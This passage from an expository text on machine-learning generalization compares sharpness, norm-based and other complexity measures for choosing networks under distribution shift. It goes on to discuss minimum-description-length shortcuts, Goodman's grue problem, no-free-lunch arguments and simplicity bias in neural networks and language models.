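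A measure can get a good τ by tracking a single setting. Suppose depth has a large effect on the gap, and a measure tracks depth but is random between networks of equal depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that such a measure would score 0.362 on their networks. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings to get a score they call Ψ. The depth-tracking measure gets a Ψ of only 0.11, because it helps with only one of the seven settings.

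Sharpness and the PAC-Bayes measures did best overall. Many of the norm-based measures did badly, and some ranked the networks backwards. The product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, even though it comes from a proven bound on the error. A bound can hold for every network and still be too loose to rank them reliably by error.

An average like Ψ can still hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) showed that a measure's apparent reliability can depend strongly on the experimental conditions. This led Nakai and colleagues to look at *sign errors* as well. They take two configurations that differ in one setting, compare repeated runs of each, and record how often the measure puts them in the wrong order. This gives a spread of error rates, so a setting on which the measure fails remains visible. They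 can also give less weight to pairs whose gaps are too close to tell apart. With 10,000 test images, their formula ignores differences below about two percentage points.

### Rankings on corrupted photographs

Both earlier studies mainly concerned new data of the same kind as the training data. Nakai and colleagues tested whether the rankings hold when the kind of data changes. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on two altered versions of the test set. One corrupts single images, and the other turns each image into a sequence of slightly different frames. The task stays the same, since the correct label for a noisy picture of a frog is still "frog". They used three architectures: a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet, and a design called Network in Network. Varying the training settings gave them 12,975 finished runs.

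Besides the measures above, they included the *input gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes when you slightly change the picture instead of the weights, and the *calibration error*, which is how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy. They computed all the measures from the original data.

They also tested each measure directly as a way to choose a network. They sorted the runs into 26 pools, each with one architecture, one sweep of settings and one kind of altered image. For each measure, they picked the network with the lowest value in each pool. That network's *regret* is its gap minus the smallest gap in the pool, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps, so it ranges from 0 for the best possible choice to 1 for the worst. The main comparison kept only runs with a training loss (cross-entropy) of at most 0.01. They did not fix this threshold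 in advance, so they repeated the analysis without it, which gave 28 pools.

| Criterion | Ψ, ordinary test images | Ψ, corrupted images | Ψ, perturbed sequences | Regret, low training loss only | Regret, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from starting weights | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input gradient | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.144 | 0.243 |
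| Calibration error | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Parameter count | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Weight norm | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.753 | 0.590 |
| Validation accuracy | – | – | – | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Random pick | – | – | – | 0.394 | 0.478 |

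The input gradient had no useful relationship with the gap on ordinary test data, but it was one of the better measures on the altered images, so testing a measure on ordinary data alone is not enough. That makes sense, because corrupting a photograph amounts to making small changes to its pixels. All the correlations are weak, though. A Ψ of 0.2 means that about two pairs in five are in the wrong order.

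Sharpness did better than validation accuracy at choosing a network, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The 95% interval for regret is 0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. In the main comparison, choosing the network with the smallest weight norm was worse than choosing at random. Choosing by validation loss was also worse than random there, with a regret of 0.435, even though the loss is computed on the same pictures as validation accuracy. This is probably because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident network can have a poor loss and good accuracy.

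Parameter count could not distinguish between networks within either of the first two designs, since each design has a fixed size. The Network in Network models varied in width and depth. Among them, Ψ was −0.18 on the corrupted images, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps, and a penalty on size would have tended to rank the networks in the wrong order.

The results also varied with the architecture and with which training setting differed between networks. Calibration measures had an average Ψ of 0.36 on corrupted images for Network in Network, but only 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two architectures. For the ResNet, no family of measures had an average regret below 0.30, compared with 0.36 for a random pick. For Network in Network, sign errors were high when two networks differed in learning rate, and many measures did no better than chance. Sign errors were lower when the networks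 differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A measure's good average is therefore not a reliable guide for someone who is mainly tuning the learning rate.

The severity of the corruption also seems to matter. Validation accuracy had a regret of 0.13 in the pools with the mildest corruption and 0.37 in those with the worst, while sharpness stayed between 0.05 and 0.14 at every level. A measure that replaces validation when validation fails should ideally behave this way, but there were only four to ten pools at each level.

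### Why a small gap need not mean high accuracy

These regrets all concern the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. Suppose one network classifies 99% of the training images and 70% of the altered images correctly, while another manages 60% and 50%. The gaps are 29 and 10 percentage points, so a perfect ranking by gap would put the second network first, even though it gets fewer altered images right. A network that labels every image "frog" is right 10% of the time on both sets, so its gap is zero.

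Nakai and colleagues warn about this, but the limit on training loss in their main comparison removes most of the problem. A network misclassifies a picture only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less, and each such picture adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. An average loss of 0.01 therefore allows errors on at most 1.4% of the training pictures. Since every network in these pools is at least 98.5% accurate on the training data, the one with the smallest gap comes within 1.5 points of the best accuracy on the altered images. Without the limit there is no such guarantee, and a measure could get a low regret by favouring networks that had learned little, so the figure of 0.071 is weaker evidence than it looks.

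Whether a measure correlates positively or negatively with the gap can depend on which gap is used. Among ResNets that differed only in learning rate, sharpness had an average τ of 0.60 with the ordinary gap, 0.21 with the gap between training images and corrupted images, and −0.52 with the drop from clean test images to corrupted ones. The sharper networks tended to have larger ordinary gaps but to lose less accuracy when the images were corrupted, perhaps because they were less accurate on clean test images to begin with.

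An evaluator usually cares about the loss on new data, which is the training loss plus the gap. AIC's penalty can be added to the training loss because both are in the same units. Sharpness has no such conversion into units of loss. If one network has a slightly higher training loss and another is twice as sharp, an evaluator cannot tell from those numbers alone which will do better.

### Rank transfer

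Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, judged each choice of network by its loss on the new data. They first asked when an evaluator needs a substitute for validation. A shift in the data can make every network worse without changing their order, and validation then still picks a good one. They measured how well the order holds by *rank transfer*, the Spearman correlation between the networks' validation losses and their losses on the new data. It compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

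Each task had 20 or 30 pools of 48 small networks, which varied in learning rate, width, depth and amount of regularization. On the molecular tasks, the networks predicted how easily a molecule passes through a layer of intestinal cells or how readily it dissolves in fat. Rank transfer on these tasks was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the test molecules had core structures that were absent from training. It was still 0.72 in a test designed to make validation fail, where the validation data contained familiar structures and the test data contained unfamiliar ones.

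Rank transfer was near zero or slightly negative on two protein tasks. For amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, the test variants had mutations in a different part of the protein from the training variants, and rank transfer was 0.01. In the other task, Hydrophobic Core, the networks trained on the less functional half of the variants and were tested on the more functional half, and rank transfer was −0.10. Rank transfer was 0.19 on a third kind of task, predicting how cancer cells respond to unfamiliar drugs.

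The protein tasks should show whether measures of the trained network can replace validation. Nagarsekar and colleagues tried λ_max and a measure of their own that takes little compute, the average squared output of the hidden units on training examples. They derived it from a bound on curvature. When the loss is squared error, its curvature with respect to the last layer's weights depends only on the outputs that feed into that layer. The proof places this curvature between 1/m and √k times a quantity computed from those outputs, where m is the number of training examples and k the number of predictions per example. With one prediction per example and 1,000 examples, the limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The true curvature can be near the upper limit for one network and near the lower limit for another, so ranking networks by this quantity can put them in the wrong order even though the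 bound is correct. They also divided by the width of each layer and averaged over layers, which the proof does not cover.

### The measure that picked dead networks

On the amylase task, the network selected using the new measure had a lower squared error than the one selected using validation in all 20 pools, by a median of 1.39. But the typical network selected using the new measure gave nearly the same prediction for every protein, and 99.8% of its hidden units were dead, meaning they output zero for every training example checked. In 14 of the 20 pools the predictions were exactly constant, so it was impossible to compute how well they ranked the variants.

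The measure favours such networks by construction. If nearly all hidden units output zero, the average of their squared outputs is close to zero, which is the best possible score. λ_max has the same defect. The network's final output includes a constant term, and the second derivative of the squared error with respect to that constant is always 2, so λ_max can never be lower than 2. Collapsed networks have a λ_max close to this minimum. They are very simple by either measure because they have learned almost nothing.

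Their error was low because the task was so hard. Always predicting the average of the training data gives a squared error of about 1.15, while the network selected by validation had 2.54. That constant prediction would suit someone who wanted only a low squared error, but it wouldn't help a biologist decide which variants to make.

Nagarsekar and colleagues then removed every network that made constant predictions or had more than half its units dead. This left a median of 11 out of 48 networks in the amylase pools. The measure's advantage over validation fell to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. The rank transfer of 0.01 also comes from the remaining networks. It was −0.75 when the removed networks were included, because they had poor validation losses but good losses on the new data.

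Here are the median squared errors on new data for the cleaned pools of two other tasks, the molecular one built to make validation fail and Hydrophobic Core:

| Choice of network | Solubility in fat | Hydrophobic Core |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the pool | 0.477 | 20.58 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.495 | 22.92 |
| Lowest average squared output | 0.506 | 22.81 |
| Lowest λ_max | 0.521 | 25.33 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.545 | 22.50 |
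| Fewest parameters | 0.539 | 22.08 |
| Random pick | 0.535 | 23.05 |

On Hydrophobic Core, some networks were much better than those selected using either measure. Choosing the flattest network was worse than choosing at random. Among networks of the same architecture, the sharper ones did better on the new variants, with a correlation of −0.76 between sharpness and loss. An evaluator could not have detected this from the training data.

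Choosing the smallest network beat validation on this task by a statistically significant margin. The best networks in these pools were typically four times as wide as the ones validation selected, so the result mostly shows that validation selected poorly, and it is not good evidence for small networks. On the molecular task, the smallest network was no better than a random pick.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried adding each network's rank on their measure to its rank on validation loss. In the original pools, this improved results on three of the four main tasks but made them significantly worse on Hydrophobic Core. The gains came on molecular tasks, where validation loss already worked well, while Hydrophobic Core was the task where it was weakest. Their measure tracked the gap on the molecular tasks, with correlations of about 0.16 to 0.35 after they controlled for architecture and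 learning rate, but on Hydrophobic Core the correlation was −0.30.

These results are less favourable to sharpness than those of Nakai and colleagues, probably in part because the kind of shift differed. Pixel noise is a small disturbance, and a network that tolerates one kind of disturbance may well tolerate another. Predicting the behaviour of proteins that work better than any in the training data requires extrapolation, which has no clear connection with tolerating small disturbances. The networks and the criteria for success also differed. An evaluator who doesn't know what the new data will look like cannot tell which of these results applies.

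### Checks on a ranking

Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend reporting rank transfer. The evaluator can't compute it for a park without photographs, but can sometimes approximate the shift by holding out old data that differ from the rest in a similar way, as Nagarsekar and colleagues did with unfamiliar molecular structures. In the bird example, the evaluator could train the networks without the pictures in which the bird and the background don't match, then test them on those pictures. Several pools of networks are better than one, because two unrelated rankings of 48 networks will often have a correlation of 0.15 in either direction by chance, so a single pool of that size gives only a rough answer.

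A rehearsal is more useful the more closely it resembles the real shift. Nakai and colleagues used results on corrupted images to decide which measure to trust, then used that measure to choose networks for the perturbed sequences. The regret was 0.196, compared with 0.159 when they chose the measure by its record on ordinary test images. When they rehearsed on the perturbed sequences and chose networks for the corrupted images, the figures were 0.274 and 0.207. All of these beat a random pick, but the rehearsal did no better than ordinary test images, even though both shifts were forms of the same random noise. If some photographs from the park become available, even unlabelled ones, the evaluator can estimate accuracy there more directly.

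Any measure should also be compared with validation and with trivial choices such as the smallest network, the lowest training loss and a random pick. These comparisons take almost no work, and they would have shown that λ_max chooses poorly on Hydrophobic Core and ruled out most of the weight norms on corrupted photographs. A measure can correlate with the generalization gap and still choose badly, so reporting that correlation doesn't replace these comparisons.

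The last step before installing the top-ranked network is to check it for collapse. The evaluator can count the hidden units that respond to no training example and measure how much the predictions vary between inputs. Checking only for constant predictions is not enough. When Nagarsekar and colleagues removed just the constant predictors from the amylase pools, the false advantage remained because partly dead networks took their place. The check doesn't require new data. The study identified constant predictors from their predictions on the test set, but using predictions on training examples instead would have reclassified only 4 of 59,712 networks.

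Once labelled data from the new source exist, the evaluator should also compare the selected network with a constant prediction. In 18 of the 20 amylase pools, no network that survived the audit had a lower squared error than predicting the training average would have, so a better ranking could not have found one that did.

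## Why the simplest rule that fits can fail on new data

Sharpness and weight norms only roughly approximate description length, which might explain their patchy record. But even if an evaluator could compute the exact length of any rule in bits and always find the shortest one that fits the training data, that rule could still be a shortcut.

### A shorter rule with a perfect record

Yang and colleagues analyze a learner that applies minimum description length (MDL) exactly. The learner considers only rules that get every training example right and returns the shortest one. They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. (This is stricter than the definition used so far, which allows a few disagreements and doesn't mention length.) If such a shortcut exists, MDL cannot return the intended rule, because the shortcut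 also gets every training example right and is shorter.

The Occam bound still holds, and it is even lower for the shortcut than for the intended rule. With 10,000 examples, it limits the error rate to about 7% for a 1,000-bit intended rule and 1.4% for a 200-bit shortcut. Both limits apply only to new data from the same source as the examples.

In one small example, the intended rule accepts a string if it is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, such as 000111. The training set contains all 31 strings of zeros and ones up to four digits long, including the empty string, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" therefore gets every training string right. The intended rule needs a small program to compare the lengths of the two blocks, and listing two short strings can take fewer bits. When it does, minimum description length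 (MDL) selects the list, which wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same form.

The labels contain no noise, so this differs from the overfitting in the ice-cream example. The training data already includes every string in the training range, so more examples would help only if they were longer. Listing the strings needed to cover everything up to length 20 would take ten strings, or 110 digits in total, while the general rule would stay as short as before. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows that the amount of data can also change which rule gives the best compression.

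In a second example, the shortcut looks more reasonable. The inputs are diagrams of points joined by lines, with two points marked. In the positive examples, all the points form one ring and the marked points lie on opposite sides of it. In the negative examples, the points form two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule checks that the marked points are on the same ring and exactly half a turn apart. But checking only whether a path connects the marked points also gives the right answer on all of these examples, and that rule is usually simpler to state. It fails on new diagrams where the marked points are neighbours on one ring.

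### Why the shorter rule must use irrelevant context

The paper's main theorem is about language models that solve a problem in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its intermediate steps into one text, called a trace, and reads the whole trace before adding to it. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), for instance, it works out double(2) in one text and square(4) in another, and it cannot read the rest of the problem while it works on square(4).

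Let x be a full trace and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current subproblem. Extracting the relevant part a second time changes nothing, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). Assume that the correct next step depends only on Π(x). Let s be the length of the shortest rule that fits the training data when it reads only the relevant parts. Yang and colleagues prove that any rule shorter than s that fits the training data by reading full traces must depend on irrelevant context. For at least one training trace x, the rule gives the correct next step when it reads x but a different one when it reads only Π(x).

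The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a full-trace rule shorter than s fits the data and, for every training trace x, gives the same answer on x and Π(x). Then it also gives the right answer on every training example when applied only to the relevant parts. But s is the length of the shortest rule that does this, so no such full-trace rule exists.

The same argument applies to the birds if Π cuts the bird out of the photograph and puts it on a blank background. If some classifier fits all the training photographs and is shorter than every classifier that fits the cut-outs, it must depend on the background, and it will label at least one training bird differently once the background is gone. This failure doesn't require a new species or an odd pose, because the bird was in the training set.

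Yang and colleagues construct a case in which MDL chooses a context-dependent rule even though it is no shorter than the best rule for the relevant parts. An evaluator who finds no difference in length therefore cannot conclude that the context is harmless. A rule that ignores the context and fits the training data is guaranteed to be right on every new trace whose current subproblem occurred in training, whatever surrounds it, but it may still fail on a new subproblem.

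### Reading the whole trace or only the subproblem

To test this on real networks, Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to evaluate arithmetic expressions. Each had six layers and roughly ten million parameters. The arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result, so the square of 4 is 6. One version read the whole trace and the other read only the current subproblem. Both trained on the same expressions, whose traces contained at most 595 tokens (here, function names, digits and other symbols). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on new expressions, by trace length relative to that limit.

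| Trace length ÷ training limit | Whole trace | Current subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1.0–1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5–2.0 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 2.5–3.0 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| Over 5.0 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Within the training range, the two models perform indistinguishably. At twice the training limit, the whole-trace model does about as well as guessing a digit. The other model weakens only on the longest traces, partly because some of their subproblems are longer than any in training. Excluding the expressions with those subproblems raises its score on the longest traces from 76.4% to 85.0%.

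Untrained position parameters could account for much of the whole-trace model's collapse, so these scores do not show that it learned a shortcut. Both models learn separate parameters for each position in the text, and the parameters for positions far beyond the training limit were never trained. A long trace reaches those positions, while a single subproblem seldom does.

A second set of experiments is better evidence, because the shortcut is known. In one of them, an inner calculation produces a digit z. The main problem squares z twice and adds a number chosen so that the final answer is z again. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which reduces to its last digit, 1, and the problem adds 2 to get back to 3. A model that reads the whole trace can copy z. In the test, the added number changes. If it is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies z will still answer 3. The model that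 reads one subproblem at a time can't recover z to copy it, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

Both models scored 100% on new problems like those in training. On the changed problems, the whole-trace model scored 7.0% and gave the copied digit 92.7% of the time, while the other model scored 87.3%. In another experiment, the correct answer was yes or no depending on whether its position in the trace was odd or even. When the test reversed that pattern, the whole-trace model scored 9.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned the position rule. Across all six shortcuts that Yang and colleagues planted, the whole-trace model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% and followed the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases.

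Yang and colleagues did not measure the description length of what either model had learned. Their experiments show that networks will use an irrelevant cue that predicts the answer. This is what one would expect if networks prefer short rules, but they might also prefer such cues for other reasons. The researchers could also hide the irrelevant text because they knew in advance which text it was. In photographs or ordinary prose, the irrelevant parts are often hard to identify.

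### Simple in which language?

We can also think of the recursive model as using a different description language. "Copy the digit from the inner calculation" is a short rule for a model that receives the whole trace, but a model that receives only the current subproblem can't express it at all, because the digit isn't in its input.

Yang and colleagues compare languages in general. Suppose every rule that one language can describe has a description in a second language that is at most C times as long. Then the shortest rule that fits the data in the second language is also at most C times as long as the shortest in the first, so the length term in the Occam bound grows by at most the same factor. They prove that roughly this relation holds between whole-trace models and recursive ones, so the guarantees for data of the same kind are similar. But the result compares only the lengths of the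 shortest rules, which may be different rules in the two languages.

In a version of Waterbirds where every background matches its bird, the background and the bird's body both predict the label perfectly. In language A, "contains water" is a built-in command that takes 10 bits, and "has a water bird's body" takes a 300-bit program. In language B, the lengths are swapped. MDL therefore selects the background rule in language A and the body rule in language B. With 10,000 examples, the bound limits the selected rule's error to about 0.1% in either language, even though the two rules will disagree about a duck on grass.

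Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains with emeralds. Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

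Whether the green hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it. It is simpler in English, where "grue" is a contrived word with a date in its definition. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, "green" is the contrived word, because it has to be defined as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The two languages are exactly symmetrical, so nothing in their structure shows which one to use for measuring simplicity.

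Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer words with a better record of use in past predictions, which he called *entrenchment*. "Green" has figured in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any. This gives a reason to measure simplicity in English, but one based on the history of the words rather than the length of the description. It is also less helpful for a neural network, because which features are easy for the network to represent depends on its design and training, and those features may not correspond to any word people have used.

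### How far the invariance theorem helps

The invariance theorem is a well-known mathematical reply to worries about language. It concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data in a fixed programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for all data. This is because one can write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Any program in the second language then runs in the first with the interpreter placed in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length.

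With enough data, the choice of language hardly matters for predicting more data of the same kind. A 1,000-bit interpreter raises the Occam bound by up to 6.9 percentage points with 10,000 examples, but by only 0.07 points with a million.

The choice of description language can change which rule is shorter. Suppose translating a rule from one language to another adds up to 1,000 bits in either direction. If one rule is more than 2,000 bits shorter than another in the first language, it will also be shorter in the second. If the difference is smaller, the order can reverse. More data can decide between the rules when one of them makes mistakes, because each correction takes bits and the number of corrections keeps growing. But a shortcut in Yang and colleagues' sense makes no mistakes on the training data. A million more examples of the same kind would add no corrections to either rule, so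 they could not override the effect of the choice of language.

Green and grue are an extreme case because a one-line definition translates between them. The two hypotheses differ in length by only about the length of that definition, so the theorem does not help us choose between them.

### Why simplicity works as often as it does

So far, a preference for short rules may look arbitrary, and the *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to confirm this. In the version that David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learning method gets 50% of the unseen inputs right when averaged equally over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes. This is because, for every labelling that makes a prediction about an unseen input correct, there is another that differs only on that input and makes the prediction wrong. On this average, a learner that prefers simple rules does no better than one that prefers complicated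 rules.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the average is over the wrong problems. Nearly all possible labellings are patternless. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be compressed by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be compressed by even 100 bits. Real labels are much more compressible. In Waterbirds, even the background rule saves thousands of bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of a range of real datasets, and most of the label sets shrank well below their original size.

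Researchers have tested whether neural networks prefer simple functions. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image classifier on these images. The classifiers did well, even though they are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels belong together, and the columns of a table have no such arrangement. An error bound computed from each network's compressed size was close to its actual test error, so a general preference for simple functions was nearly enough to explain the performance.

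The tests on language models are closer to the question of new data because they involve continuing a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They then measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and the larger versions of GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to the simple sequences than the small ones did. In a simpler test with sequences made from two symbols, even untrained networks with random parameters favoured repetitive sequences. If the world mostly produces sequences with short formulas, a network that favours them will often continue them correctly.

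This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. Patternless problems far outnumber structured ones, but people rarely need to solve the patternless ones. However, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a problem on which a learner generalizes poorly from a test whose inputs come from a different distribution, and their answer is about the first case. The labels in Waterbirds can be compressed using either the bird or the background, so their compressibility doesn't show which rule will still work on birds in the park.

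### When the simplest model is provably right

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with a model that generates pictures of circles from a description. Each circle is large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background, which makes eight combinations. They trained the model on 50,000 pictures of each of four combinations: a starting one and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The model also produced good pictures of the other four, which differ from the starting one in two or three attributes.

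Many other models would fit the same training pictures and produce nonsense for the new combinations. To compare the right solution with wrong ones, Ge and colleagues used a simpler task in which a small network receives three numbers and must return them unchanged. The training inputs cluster around four corners of a cube, (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the test inputs cluster around the other four. A network trained normally got the test corners right. They then trained more than a hundred others to return the numbers unchanged at the training corners and do something else at the test corners, such as swapping one corner for another. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the normally trained one.

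That sum is the square of the weight norm. In experiments by Nakai and colleagues, selecting networks for corrupted photographs by weight norm worked less well than picking at random. Those networks had all learned the same task with different settings. Ge and colleagues made an easier comparison, between one regular function and functions that they had deliberately distorted. None of the distorted functions was a likely shortcut, so the experiment shows only that arbitrary behaviour at the test corners requires a larger weight norm than regular behaviour.

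Their theorem starts from an explicit assumption. Among all the models that fit the training distribution as well as possible, the true one is the simplest, by some measure R fixed in advance, such as the sum of squared parameters. In the first version, the true model is simpler than every rival by at least a gap Δ. The learner minimizes the training loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The relation between input and output must stay the same on the new data, and some further technical conditions apply. With enough examples, it then holds with high probability that

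extra loss on the new data ≤ c × (T + B²V/Δ²) × (log n)/n

where "extra" is relative to the true model, n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. T is large when the new data depend on aspects of the model that the training data barely constrain. B describes how far the average loss on a sample can stray from its expected value, and V measures how much the penalty itself distorts the true model's predictions on the new data. Halving the gap Δ quadruples the second term.

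This works because of how λ is set. A more complex model may fit the sample better than the true model by chance, but only by about 2B√(log n/n). Ge and colleagues set λ to 8B√(log n/n)/Δ. Since the other model's complexity is greater by at least Δ, its penalty is larger by at least 8B√(log n/n), which outweighs its better fit. λ also shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the penalty distorts the chosen model less and less.

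In a second version, some rivals can be almost as simple as the true model, as long as their parameters are also almost the same as the true model's. The extra loss still falls to zero, but a little more slowly.

This is a very strong guarantee, because it covers a new distribution without requiring any data from it. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the simplest model that fits is the true one, and the learner cannot check this without using the new data. Suppose that a shortcut is the simplest model instead, and that the theorem's other conditions hold for it. The same calculation then shows that the learner settles on the shortcut, and more training data would make this outcome more certain.

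### Solutions that are too good to be true

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, think that shortcuts are usually the simplest rules that fit, at least for difficult problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce brains that can recognise objects, and engineers worked on the same problem for decades. If a trivial rule now appears to solve it, the rule is probably exploiting some accident of the dataset. Their example is a horse detector that responds to green grass, which may work in Spain but will fail in snow-covered Siberia. They call this attitude the "too-good-to-be-true prior", a prior being a belief held before seeing the data. They agree with Occam's razor that favouring simple solutions is usually sensible, but they distrust trivial solutions to problems that have resisted a lot of effort.

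This suggests a test that needs no new data. An evaluator can train a very simple network on the same task, and if it does nearly as well as a powerful one, there is reason to doubt that the powerful network's score will hold on new data. Dagaev and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour revealed the digit. A simple network scored 97.0% and a powerful one 99.9%. On digits without the telltale colours, the simple network fell to 61.7% and the powerful one to 38.4%, so the powerful network had relied on colour even more heavily.

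The warning sign is hard to interpret here because ordinary digits are also easy. Trained on digits without the colours, the simple network still got 90.8% right and the powerful one 99.6%. The warning sign was clearer on a harder set of photographs with 200 classes. A simple network trained and tested on the original photographs scored 8.5%. When Dagaev and colleagues gave each class its own visual texture, the score rose to 70.1%. An evaluator who has only the textured photographs would not see the increase, but should still find 70% surprising for such a limited network on such a hard task.

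They also used the simple network to train a better one. They weighted each training picture by the probability that the simple network assigns to the wrong answer, so pictures it classifies correctly with high confidence get little weight. To test this, they took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and added a small coloured line to 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. After ordinary training, a powerful network did badly on test pictures with the colours swapped. When trained with the weights, it did about equally well whether the line was the right colour, the wrong colour or missing.

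The method's success depends on how simple the simple network is. When Dagaev and colleagues took the weights from a powerful network instead, they could use them to tell whether a picture had a line with 70% accuracy, which is no better than assuming that no picture has one. With the simple network's weights, the accuracy was 92%. But even the simple network was sometimes too capable. The benefit tended to be smaller for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the weighting discarded something useful that the simple network had learned about them. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees the right choice of simple network, so an evaluator has to use knowledge from outside the data to judge how hard the problem ought to be.

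### The condition on which the two sides differ

Ge and colleagues and Dagaev and colleagues make opposite assumptions about whether the intended rule is simpler than every wrong rule that fits the training data. If it is, a learner that chooses the simplest rule that fits will find the intended one, but if a wrong rule is simpler, the learner will find a shortcut instead. Complexity has to be measured in the language the learner uses, which may differ from the evaluator's.

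Whether the result is positive depends on both the problem and the training data. A simplified version of the three-number task shows this. Suppose the learner can use only linear rules, in which each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, and measures complexity as the sum of the squared weights. The intended rule, which returns the three numbers unchanged, has three weights of 1 and six of 0, so its complexity is 3. If the learner trains on the four corners that Ge and colleagues used, no other linear rule fits, so it must find the intended one.

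Suppose the training data contain only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). The rule "output the average of the inputs three times" also fits. It has nine weights of 1/3, so its complexity is 9 × 1/9 = 1. The difference is now 1 − 3 = −2, and the learner chooses the averaging rule. Given (1,0,0), that rule returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The problem and the measure of simplicity are the same in both cases, but the first training set changes each input separately, while in the second all three inputs always change together, much as birds and backgrounds do in Waterbirds. With (1,0,0) added to the second set, the simplest rule gets the first number right but still averages the other two, so it turns (0,1,0) into (0, 1/2, 1/2).

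## Predicting which rule a network has learned

An evaluator who cannot tell whether the intended rule is the simplest one can still use complexity to predict what a network will learn. The evaluator lists the rules that would do fairly well on the training data, calculates a complexity penalty in bits for each, and predicts that training will settle on the rule with the lowest penalty. Here the penalty serves as a theory of the learner, so predicting that the network will learn a shortcut is as useful as predicting that it won't.

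In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues develop this theory from two-part MDL. They give each rule a total cost of

L + N × e

where L is the rule's description length, N is the number of training examples, and e is the rule's excess bits per example. The excess is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode a label using the rule's predictions instead of the best predictions anyone could make from the same input. Labels that are partly random take some bits even with the best predictions, but that amount is the same for every rule and doesn't affect the comparison.

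Correcting the background rule on the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures takes 1,370 bits, or about 0.29 excess bits per picture. If a rule that recognises every bird is 2,000 bits longer than the background rule, it gives a shorter total description, counting both rule and corrections, only above about 7,000 pictures. With these description lengths, the network should therefore learn the background rule.

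### A window of dataset sizes

Suppose the bird photographs come from several nature reserves, and that three rules are available. The shortcut looks at the background. The robust rule looks at the bird. The third rule uses small clues, such as the date stamp that each camera prints, to work out which reserve a picture came from, and then applies what is peculiar to that reserve. Marty and colleagues call such sources of data *environments*. With made-up prices, the totals in bits are:

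| Rule | Description length | Excess bits per example | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 50,000 examples | Total, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 10,100 | 200,100 |
| Robust rule | 2,100 | 0.02 | 2,120 | 3,100 | 22,100 |
| Environment rule | 10,100 | 0 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

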